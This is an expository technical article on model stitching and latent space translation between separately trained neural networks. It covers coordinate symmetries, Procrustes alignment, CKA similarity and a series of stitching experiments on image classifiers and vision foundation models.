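# Model stitching and unsupervised translation between independently trained latent spaces

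## Why separately trained networks cannot read each other's vectors

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained neural network to the later layers of another. Latent space translation, a related technique, converts the vectors that one network computes internally into vectors that a second network can use. Both are needed because two networks trained separately, even on the same data and with the same design, almost never represent what they have learned in the same coordinates. Engineers use these techniques to reuse parts of models without retraining. Researchers also use them to compare networks, since how easily two networks can be connected is evidence about whether they have learned the same thing. Translation is unsupervised when it is done without knowing which vectors in one network correspond to which vectors in the other.

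A network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A photograph enters as pixel values and leaves each layer as a new list of numbers, one per unit of that layer. If the layer has D units, this list is a point, called the photograph's embedding, in a D-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks the embeddings of N inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Most methods for comparing networks start from two such matrices.

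### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Training scores a network on its final output, so the score doesn't determine which unit of a middle layer carries which information. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function.

Reordering a layer's units is the simplest case. A hidden layer passes on the sum $\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and offset of unit j, $a_j$ its outgoing weights and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. Shuffling the units along with their weights and offsets changes the order of the terms but not the sum. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and the orderings of successive layers multiply, so a network with hidden widths $n_1, \ldots, n_L$ has at least $\prod_l n_l!$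 equivalent versions, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes.

Rotating a layer's output gives a continuous family of further versions of the same network. Suppose the next layer multiplies the output X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X by XQ, where Q is a rotation, and W by $Q^\top W$, the product is $XQQ^\top W = XW$, so everything downstream stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this works with any invertible matrix A, using $A^{-1}$ to undo it.

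The next layer can always undo a rotation of a layer's output, but the layer itself may be unable to produce the rotated output. A ReLU layer, for example, outputs no negative numbers, and a rotated version of its output generally contains some. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear maps applied before each common nonlinearity are equivalent to a linear map applied after it. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings of single units. They tested this on small image classifiers by transforming the input to one ReLU layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

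Transformers allow the full rotation in the residual stream, a running vector that each block reads through one linear map and adds its output to through another. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that this stream can be rotated by any Q without changing the network's output. Multiplying the token embeddings and every block's output weights by Q rotates the stream, and multiplying every block's input weights and the final prediction weights by $Q^\top$ cancels the rotation. The rotation must be the same at every depth because each block adds its output to the same running vector. The proof also requires the normalization step between blocks to commute with rotation. RMSNorm does, because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, but *SliceGPT* shows how to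 fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checked the cancellation numerically to about 14 decimal places and confirmed that rotating without the compensating change alters the function.

### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, two models, A and B, each have a two-unit layer and receive the same three inputs. B's vectors for these inputs are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

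| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| truck | (−4, 0) | (0, −4) |

All the distances are the same in both models. The cat, for example, is 2 units from the dog and about 6.1 units from the truck. But the cosine similarity between A's cat and B's cat, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is zero, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. It is also zero between A's dog and B's dog, and between A's truck and B's truck. Feeding A's vectors to B without conversion gives results close to nonsense, because A's cat is nearest to B's dog and A's truck is nearest to B's cat.

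The source model A supplies the vectors, and the target model B receives them. A bridge is a map from A's space to B's. Most bridges in the literature are affine maps, which send a vector x to xM + b for some matrix M and offset b. An affine map can stretch, shear and shift points, so it generally preserves neither distances nor angles. An orthogonal map is an affine map with no offset and with $M^\top M = I$. It can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves every length and angle.

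If the data are paired, meaning that one has both models' vectors for the same inputs, the best orthogonal map has a closed form. The Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal W that minimizes $\|XW - Y\|$, where the rows of X and Y are the paired vectors and the norm is the square root of the summed squared entries. Since W preserves lengths, the squared error equals $\|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top X^\top Y)$, and only the last term depends on W. Write the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where U and V are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries. The trace is then largest when $W = UV^\top$. For the three inputs above,

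$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 24 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = I, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 24 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This W maps (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which is B's vector for cat. It also maps the other two points exactly, so the error is zero.

### Scoring similarity with CKA

One may want to know whether two layers are alike without building any map. Kornblith and colleagues brought centered kernel alignment, or CKA, into the study of networks for this purpose. It compares the two models' tables of pairwise similarities between inputs. In its linear form, with each column of X and Y shifted to have mean zero,

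$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor uniform scaling changes it. Models A and B score exactly 1.

A similarity score that also ignores stretching is less useful, even though the next layer could undo a stretch too. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unchanged by all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs. They also compared ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, where each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older score that ignores stretching, did so 1.4% and 10.6% of the time.

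However, CKA doesn't reliably show whether two representations hold the same information. Suppose model C has A's points with the second coordinate multiplied by four. C's next layer can divide by four and give the same outputs as A, but the CKA between A and C is only 0.66, and in C the cat is farther from the dog than from the truck. Now suppose model D has A's points with the second coordinate set to zero. Cat and dog then have the same vector, so no later layer can separate them, yet the CKA between A and D is 0.997. This happens because CKA weights directions by how much the data vary along them, and the only coordinate that separates cat from dog accounts for little of the variation. The choice of inputs also matters. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a score on a finite sample in general certifies only the representations of the inputs in that sample.

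### How far real networks resemble the example

The symmetries guarantee that two networks could differ by a rotation and nothing else. Whether trained networks actually do is an empirical matter.

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) gives the closest real counterpart to the toy example. Moschella trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, several times on images of handwritten digits. Its middle layer had just two units, so one can plot the latent space directly. The plots look like rotated and slightly distorted copies of one another, and the distances between embeddings stay nearly the same from run to run.

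*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors into more interpretable features, on one version and applied it to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average vector. After a single Procrustes rotation to align the two models' vectors, the reconstructions recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked like uniformly random draws from all possible rotations. This roughly fits an earlier argument by Kornblith and colleagues that if the random starting weights favour no direction, gradient descent is as likely to produce a given solution as any rotated copy of it.

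The reconstruction scores do not establish McCann's conclusion that the models compute the same function up to rotation. On a smaller transformer in the same paper, random noise with matching mean and covariance also reached 94% to 98%, so a high score there requires little more than matching those statistics. A stricter test measures whether individual features respond to the same text in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation in Pythia from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, a real gain that leaves much unexplained. Godfrey and colleagues reached a compatible result for image classifiers. Joining two networks with only reorderings and rescalings lowered accuracy by less than about ten points at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so networks from different seeds differ by more than the order and scale of their units.

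All these comparisons involve models with no common history. A lineage is a group of models descended from the same trained or initialized ancestor, such as a base model and its fine-tuned variants. Members of a lineage start out with the same coordinates, so a vector from one may work in another without translation. How long that lasts depends on how much training follows. When McCann compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia run with its final one, direct transfer also failed, although the rotation between them was only about half as far from the identity (no rotation) as the rotation between separate seeds. Shared descent can also be hard to detect. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model with suitably rotated weights gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so someone could hide a copy from any check that compares weights entry by entry.

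### What a bridge can learn from

Methods for converting one network's vectors into a form another can use differ mainly in the information they need beforehand. With labelled examples of a task, one can place a small trainable map, called a stitching layer, between the two networks and adjust it until the combination gives the right answers. The converted vectors don't have to match the ones the second network would produce itself.

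With paired vectors, we can fit a map between the two spaces directly, using Procrustes or ordinary regression. In D dimensions, D linearly independent pairs determine the map if it is exactly orthogonal, and D + 1 pairs in general position determine it if it is exactly affine. Real relations are only approximate, so more pairs help. The two models can take different kinds of input. For example, Moschella treats an image and its caption as a pair because they share their meaning.

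When only a few pairs are available, they can serve as anchors, fixed reference points for describing every other input by its similarity to them. In the example, the dog is 2 units from the cat and 6.1 from the truck in both models, regardless of the coordinates each model uses.

The hardest case is unpaired data, where we have a set of vectors from each model but don't know which vectors correspond. Someone who steals a database of embeddings without access to the model that made them is in this position. They can only compare the shapes of the two clouds of vectors, which may not be enough. In the example, the distances identify the truck because it is far from both other points. But swapping the two coordinates sends A's truck to B's truck, A's cat to B's dog and A's dog to B's cat with zero error, so no computation on those three points can tell this wrong map from the right one. Larger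 clouds may be irregular enough to rule out such mirror images if the two models arrange their inputs alike. Similar arrangements would be more likely if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is true, the conjecture that models converge on a common representation as they grow more capable.

### Three meanings of "the same"

Functional equivalence is the claim that two networks, or parts of them, compute the same thing and can replace each other. People mean at least three different things by it.

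Two networks have similar geometry if they place the same inputs at similar relative distances, which CKA and Procrustes fit measure. Their parts are interchangeable if the later layers of one still work on vectors from the other. This depends on how much conversion is allowed between them. A and B are interchangeable given a rotation, while A and C also need a stretch, and a sufficiently powerful converter could do much of the computation itself. Two networks have identical input-output behaviour if they give the same output for every input, even if their internal computations differ.

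None of these can substitute for the others. C behaves just like A but has a different geometry, while D has almost the same geometry as A but can no longer tell a cat from a dog. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed analytically that such mismatches are general in two-layer linear networks, and found them in simulations of nonlinear ones. They also found that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. This may partly explain why trained networks agree more than the symmetries require.

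It is hard to establish that two models behave the same way, because one can only test some inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree only because the test was easy, and disagree on unfamiliar data. Even close agreement does not show that the models work the same way inside. McCann's smaller experiment used pairs of transformers trained to track nested brackets, with the same input and output weights but separately trained interiors. Three of the four pairs met a strict threshold for matching outputs, and the fourth missed it by a factor of about two. But the damage from removing a component in one model only loosely predicted the damage in the other, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

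## How a stitching layer joins two networks

Interchangeability is the most practical of these meanings to test: one stitches two networks together and checks whether the combination still does its job.

Call the source network f and the target network g. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the first i layers of f, and $g_{>j}$ for the layers of g that come after layer j. The stitched model is

$$h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i},$$

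where the right-hand part acts first. An input passes through the first i layers of f, the stitching layer T converts the resulting vectors, and the remaining layers of g turn them into an answer. Both f and g stay frozen, meaning that their weights never change. Training adjusts only T. If the two networks have the same design, the cut usually comes at the same depth in both, so i = j.

Experimenters fit T on training data and then measure h on new inputs. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, express the result as a stitching penalty,

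$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} L(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}) - L(g),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the family of stitching layers one allows and L is the error on the task. If g misclassifies 5% of images and h misclassifies 8%, the penalty is three points. A penalty of zero means that g works as well on the source's representation as on its own, and a negative penalty means that it works better. Training may miss the best T in the family, so the true penalty can be smaller than the measured one.

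### How much the stitching layer may do

T has to be flexible enough to convert coordinates but too simple to perform the task itself. Without T, the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Too much flexibility also makes the test unreliable. When Bansal and colleagues retrained all the later layers on top of frozen early ones, the results could fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

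The standard stitching layer for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, is a 1×1 convolution. A layer in such a network outputs a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. The 1×1 convolution multiplies the list of channel values at every position by the same matrix. The third layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a 13×13 grid and 384 channels. A 1×1 convolution between two such layers has 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights, while an unrestricted linear map between all 64,896 numbers in each would have more than four billion.

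The 1×1 convolution also can't carry information from one part of the image to another. If a layer's grid positions were shuffled in the same way for every image, CKA would still give a perfect score between the shuffled layer and the original, because shuffling is an orthogonal map, but a 1×1 stitch could not undo it. Bansal and colleagues also tried filters up to nine positions wide, and the error hardly changed.

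Transformers represent an input as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image, with one vector per token. T is usually token-wise, meaning it applies the same affine map to each token's vector and doesn't mix tokens. For a vision transformer with 768 numbers per token, Bansal and colleagues used a single 768 × 768 matrix.

### Four training objectives

What a successful stitch means depends on what T learned to do. Suppose we have inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, and let $p_h(c \mid x)$ be the probability that h gives to class c. Task-loss matching with hard labels minimizes the ordinary classification loss,

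$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \log p_h(y_k \mid x_k).$$

This rewards only correct answers, so T may pass vectors to g that are unlike any g produces itself. That is one reason critics question how much a low penalty proves about similarity.

One can also replace the correct labels with the target's own predictions, known as soft labels:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_c p_g(c \mid x_k) \log p_h(c \mid x_k).$$

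This rewards h for imitating g, including its mistakes. If g gives a photograph of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat, the loss is lowest when h also gives it a 60% chance.

Direct matching ignores the output and compares vectors at the cut:

$$L_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left\| T(f_{\le i}(x_k)) - g_{\le j}(x_k) \right\|^2.$$

Fitting T to map the source's vectors to the target's needs no labels and doesn't require running the later layers of g. If T is linear, the least-squares solution has a closed form. With the source's vectors as the rows of A and the target's as the rows of B, it is $M = A^{+}B$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalized inverse that exists for any matrix. Restricting M to orthogonal matrices gives the Procrustes solution instead.

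Direct matching can miss errors that matter to the later layers, because it weights all squared error equally. In the cat, dog and truck example, a map that erased the one coordinate separating the cat from the dog would still have a low squared error.

Final-feature matching moves the comparison to the end of the target:

$$L_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left\| g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x_k))) - g(x_k) \right\|^2.$$

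In this formula, g is the target network without its classifier, so it outputs a set of feature vectors. The objective again uses no labels, but it now penalizes an error at the cut only to the extent that the error changes the final features.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether differently trained image classifiers capture the same information. Their target network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On its own, it misclassified 43% of the validation images. The three source networks had similar designs but separately trained weights. One was trained on ImageNet, another on Places, a collection of scene images, and the third on a mixture of both. Lenc and Vedaldi trained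 the stitching layers on ImageNet labels with task-loss matching. The table gives the error of each stitched model, in percent.

| Cut after layer | ImageNet source | Mixed source | Places source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%, close to random guessing. With a trained map, the first layer of every source network could perfectly replace AlexNet's own. The errors rose at deeper cuts, most of all for the network that had not been trained on ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a general-purpose way and that later layers are specialized for their task.

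Part of the rise might come from the difficulty of training T, however. To check this, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network to itself in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2018), an expanded version of the same work. The perfect T is then the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged. Training T from random weights didn't quite find the identity map, and accuracy fell modestly. Some of the penalty in any such experiment therefore comes from imperfect optimization rather than from differences between the representations.

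The expanded study also joined networks of different designs. VGG16, a deeper classifier, has an error of 28.5%. When its convolutional layers supplied the vectors for AlexNet's later layers, AlexNet's error fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Feeding AlexNet's features into VGG16's later layers almost always made VGG16 worse. A symmetric score such as CKA cannot show this difference.

Lenc and Vedaldi found a similar asymmetry within a single network. They could often use a linear map to send a deep layer's output back to an earlier layer, so that the image passed through some layers twice, with little loss of accuracy. Skipping layers usually reduced accuracy more. Apparently, a linear map can undo much of what several layers have computed but can't substitute for those layers.

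### Stitching connectivity

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representation or each learn a different one. They first trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The designs ranged from a five-layer convolutional network to a 164-layer one and included a vision transformer.

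For each pair, Bansal and colleagues replaced the first layer of g with that of f, then the first two, and so on, producing a sequence of stitched models from g to f. If every model in the sequence has a low test error, the two networks are "stitching-connected". All the pairs were, with penalties of at most about three points, and networks trained on non-overlapping sets of images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that this holds for almost any two networks produced by the same training procedure, given a natural design and dataset. That would be a substantial regularity, because a large network can fit its training data in a great many ways.

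As a control, they also used an untrained network as the source. The penalty was high at deep cuts, which suggests that T was not learning the task by itself, but it was low at the first few layers. Success at a shallow cut is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because the many remaining layers of g can work with almost any reasonable encoding of the image.

Bansal and colleagues next varied the training method. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for example by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph. Stitching several of these to a network trained on ImageNet labels gave penalties of up to five points. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded three points. They explain that the two measures differ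 because stitching ignores directions that the task doesn't use. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector would lower CKA, for example, but T could discard them.

Better representations also improved weaker models. Bansal and colleagues took a network trained on 10,000 images and replaced its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000. The stitched model made fewer errors than the weaker network did alone. Early layers from wider networks, or from networks trained for longer, could improve weaker counterparts in the same way. Putting a narrower network's early layers into a wider network didn't help.

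This compatibility suggests that, at least for image classifiers of similar design, more data and more training refine the same kind of representation. The stronger network could instead have learned features that the weaker one's later layers could not use.

### Affine maps and where to start them

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), an independent study from about the same time, compared the training objectives on the same pairs of networks. It used three convolutional designs: a simple ten-layer network and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, trained to recognize 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The two networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights, and T was always a single affine map.

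Task-loss matching with soft labels restored almost all of the target's accuracy on ResNet-20. The worst cut, just after the first layer, still kept 80% of it. Hard labels led to the same main findings. Direct matching by least squares did clearly worse, with fairly good accuracy at many layers but a collapse at several others. At later layers, a Procrustes rotation did as well as an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space.

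The least-squares solution was still useful as a starting point. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the stitching layer from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Training from random starts sometimes got stuck at poor solutions, while training from least-squares starts did consistently well. As training on the task loss moved T away from the least-squares solution, the vectors necessarily matched less closely, but the stitched model's predictions came closer to the target's.

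Two further tests showed that the directions along which vectors vary most are not always the ones that matter for the task. When T could pass only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss matching chose more useful ones than least squares did. When a penalty forced 80% to 90% of the entries of T to zero, direct matching failed badly, but task-loss matching still found a map that worked. These sparse maps did worse than full ones, so the relation between two networks is generally more complex than a pairing of single units.

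The solution is also not always unique. For most layers of the ten-layer network, averaging two successful stitching matrices gave a third that worked about as well. In the first three layers, averaging failed, even though the original matrices gave high accuracy. A working T may therefore be one of many, and its entries need not represent a single true correspondence between the networks.

### Stitching vision foundation models

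Most of these experiments joined small networks trained on the same dataset. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method also works for vision foundation models, which are large general-purpose image models trained in very different ways. Their main pair was DINOv2, trained on about 142 million unlabeled images, and SigLIP2, trained largely by matching images with text. Both have 24 layers and, at the image sizes used, divide an image into 576 patches, so a token-wise map can connect them.

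Mai and colleagues tested on a balanced subset of fMoW, a set of satellite images showing 62 kinds of land use and facilities, such as airfields and ports. The subset had 14,260 training and 1,612 test images. As a baseline, they trained a linear probe, a single linear classifier on frozen final features, for each model. DINOv2 reached 46.7% and SigLIP2 53.5%. Their T was a small two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers, which made it more flexible than the affine maps of earlier work.

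Training with the task loss alone worked poorly at shallow cuts. With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the target, cutting after layer 2 gave 25.1% accuracy, about half of what either model achieved with a linear probe. Mai and colleagues then trained in two stages, first matching features without labels and then using the task loss. Matching final features in the first stage raised accuracy at layer 2 to 51.7%. The table shows accuracy on fMoW, in percent, after task-loss training from three starting points.

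| Source → target, cut | Random start | Direct matching first | Final-feature matching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 2 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 51.7 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 14 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 22 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 2 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 53.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 14 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 22 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

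The label-free stage accounted for nearly all the accuracy at layer 2. For DINOv2 into SigLIP2, final-feature matching followed only by a linear probe gave 51.4%. Direct matching alone gave 49.4%, and the task-loss stage after it lowered accuracy to 33.1%.

Direct matching has trouble at shallow cuts because small errors can grow as they pass through the frozen layers. Suppose T misses the target's vector by a small error e. To a first approximation, the error in the final features is Je, where J is the product of the matrices that describe how each remaining layer responds to a small change in its input. If every layer stretched the error by a factor of 1.2, the two layers after a cut at layer 22 would multiply it by 1.44, but the 22 layers after a cut at layer 2 would multiply it by about 55. Real layers stretch some directions and shrink others, and direct matching doesn't account for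 which are which. Mai and colleagues found that direct matching left tiny errors at the cut but much larger ones at the output, especially for shallow cuts. Final-feature matching kept the errors at the cut about as small and greatly reduced those at the output.

Mai and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failure of task-loss matching. They argue that the training signal has to travel back from the classifier through all the frozen layers to reach T, which starts from random weights. Distance can't be the whole reason, since final-feature matching sends its signal back through the same layers. The amount of information in the signal probably matters too. A label only identifies one of 62 classes for the entire image, while the target's final features provide a detailed vector to match at each patch.

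The form of T also mattered. When a linear map replaced the two-layer network, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 reached only 26.1%, while the opposite direction reached 50.3%. At layer 22, the linear map came within about two points of the two-layer network in both directions. Whether two models count as stitchable depends on the layer where they are joined, the direction, the map and the training objective.

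### The self-stitch control

At layer 22, both stitched models scored above 71%, far above the linear probes of their parent models. Some or all of this gain of almost 20 points may come from the trainable nonlinear layer in the stitched model rather than from combining the two models. That layer has learned from fMoW labels, and the linear probes have no such layer.

Mai and colleagues separated the two effects with a self-stitch. They inserted the same kind of stitching layer at the same place in a single model, giving $g_{>j} \circ T \circ g_{\le j}$, and trained it the same way on the same data. This adds the same capacity without a second model. If the cross-model stitch performs as well as the self-stitch, the source's vectors work as well in the target as the target's own. If it performs better, the gain comes from the source.

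At layer 22, the self-stitches reached 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, while the cross-model stitches reached 72.2% and 71.8%. Most of the improvement over the linear probes therefore came from the added layer and its training on the task. The second model added about two points over the better self-stitch, or 31 to 37 of the 1,612 test images. Consistent with this, when T was trained at layer 22 only to match final features, without the task loss, DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scored 54.7%, barely above the probe on SigLIP2 alone.

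The remaining advantage is small but appears in most of the other comparisons, including tests on animal species and on labelling each pixel of a scene. One exception is a set of aircraft photographs, on which SigLIP2 into DINOv2 at layer 22 scored 91.0% and the DINOv2 self-stitch scored 91.2%.

A deep stitch can outperform both self-stitched models, and the individual predictions show how. On 313 fMoW test images, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right. The stitched models got 194 and 193 of these right, depending on direction, compared with 164 for the DINOv2 self-stitch. They also got 47 and 54 images right that both self-stitched models got wrong, but this was roughly balanced by the 40 and 52 they got wrong that both got right. The gain therefore came mainly from keeping the correct answer when only one self-stitched model had it.

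The quality of the source limits what a stitched model can do. CLIP, an older image-text model, was weaker than DINOv2 on this task. With CLIP as the source and DINOv2 as the target, the layer-22 stitch scored 64.0%, well below the DINOv2 self-stitch. With DINOv2 as the source and CLIP as the target, it scored 71.9%, compared with 60.7% for the CLIP self-stitch. Later layers cannot recover details that the source has discarded. A cut at layer 22 also leaves only two layers of the target in use, so the source does most of the processing.

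Mai and colleagues also trained T on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite photographs, using final-feature matching alone. At layer 22, this lowered accuracy on fMoW by less than one point and raised it slightly on the animal species. These results are better evidence of a general correspondence between the two models than the high scores after task training, because T could not adapt to the test task.

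### Stitching for efficient deployment

A developer who wants to run an image model on many devices needs versions of different sizes. Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, make these by stitching together pretrained models from one family. They obtained 71 networks, including the three originals, from the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, a vision transformer. Each stitched network uses the early layers of a smaller model and the later layers of a larger one, and a device can change the switching point at runtime to suit its available computing power.

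The stitching layers start from a least-squares solution computed on 100 images. All 71 networks then train together for 50 passes through ImageNet, with a randomly chosen one updated at each step. Training every network separately for 300 passes would take about 22 times as much computation as the joint training and the original training of the three models combined. A network with three blocks of the small model and nine of the base model reached 82.0% accuracy, about the same as the full base model, with 19% less computation. Networks stitched from the tiny and small models did worse than the same designs trained individually.

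These results aren't a strict test of compatibility, because Pan and colleagues also updated the weights of the original models. When they trained the stitching layers alone, only some combinations worked well.

Choosing where to cut is a problem of its own. Three DeiT models with 12 blocks each allow 432 possible stitches from a smaller model to a larger one. Pan and colleagues join only models of neighbouring size, at roughly corresponding depths. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, replace this rule with a score that doesn't require training any stitching layer. They attach a small classifier to every block and compare the resulting class probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P^f_i$ and $P^g_j$ are the predictions after block i of f and block j of g, the score is

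$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{D(P^f_i, P^g_j)}{D(P^g_j, P^g_{j+1})},$$

where D is the KL divergence averaged over test images. A low score is better. The numerator is small if the two blocks already lead to similar predictions. The denominator is large if the next block of g changes the predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that it can absorb a mismatch.

With the same amount of fine-tuning, this selection gave up to 1.21 points higher ImageNet accuracy than the rule based on neighbouring sizes, or equal accuracy with 1.33 times less computation. For Swin, another family of vision transformers, the best plan skipped the middle-sized model and stitched the tiny one directly to the base one. Choosing the cuts by CKA did worse than the simple rule. In a small test on language models, Sanyal and colleagues joined the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Their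 choice of cut produced a somewhat smaller stitched model than a rule based on counting layers, and its answers overlapped slightly more with the reference answers.

Stitching can also reduce the computing resources needed to run several models at once. Some systems that answer questions about images give a language model features from two or more vision models, so each image must pass through all of them. The VFM Stitch Tree, which Mai and colleagues propose, runs the early layers of only one model. It then sends their output to that model's later layers and, through a stitching layer, to the later layers of the others.

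Mai and colleagues tried this in a system that combined CLIP and DINOv2. Running both models in full doubles the computation for vision. Sharing the first 14 layers added 39% to the computation of a single model and kept 84% of the average benefit of adding the second. Sharing 22 layers added 4.3% and kept 45%. The benefit kept varied widely between tests. With 22 shared layers, it was about 80% on one benchmark but only 12% to 38% on the question types of another. Even running both models in full gave a modest benefit, raising accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 91.75% to 92.72%.

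## What a working stitch shows about functional equivalence

For the engineering uses just described, a stitched model only has to work. Researchers who stitch networks to compare them must also infer that two networks represent the same information if the target's later layers work when given the source's vectors. Bansal and colleagues made this inference when they took low stitching penalties as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same representation.

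There is a good case for the inference. Training fitted the target's later layers to one network's vectors, and an affine T can neither do much computation nor restore information that the source has discarded. Bansal and colleagues also found that an untrained source does badly at deep cuts. If a stitched model is as accurate as the target, the source's vectors must therefore contain the information required for the target's answers, in a form that is easy to extract. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) write in *Model Stitching* that two representations that can serve similar purposes encode similar information in some sense.

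A working stitch may not show that two networks represent the same information, because the target may represent much more than it needs for its answers. A classifier needs at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about each image to name the right one of ten classes, but its middle layers may hold far more. Two networks could agree on those 3.3 bits while differing in everything else.

### Stitches between mismatched layers

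If a working stitch indicates shared information, a layer should stitch well to the layer at the same depth in another network and less well to distant ones. Hernandez and colleagues expected this pattern in 16 small ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. The networks had 10 to 18 layers and classified CIFAR-10 images with more than 90% accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, but Hernandez and colleagues joined every block of the source to every block of the target, for all 256 ordered pairs of designs. Where the two grids differed in size, T also resized the source's grid to match the target's.

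A source layer stitched well to its counterpart in the target and to every earlier target layer, however far apart the two were. Success depended on relative depth. If the source has I layers and the target J, a stitch from layer i to layer j worked whenever i/I was at least j/J. The same pattern appeared between an 18-layer and a 34-layer ResNet. Stitches from an early source layer to a late target layer did poorly. So did most stitches involving an untrained network, which suggests that the stitching map T was not solving the task by itself.

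Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. T may only have to pass on the class of the image, which a late layer already holds in a convenient form. Or T may be "hacking" the target by producing vectors that are unlike any the target computes but still lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured the distance between T's output and the target's own vectors, both for a T trained on the task and for one trained to match those vectors directly. The distance was usually larger for the T trained on the task, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

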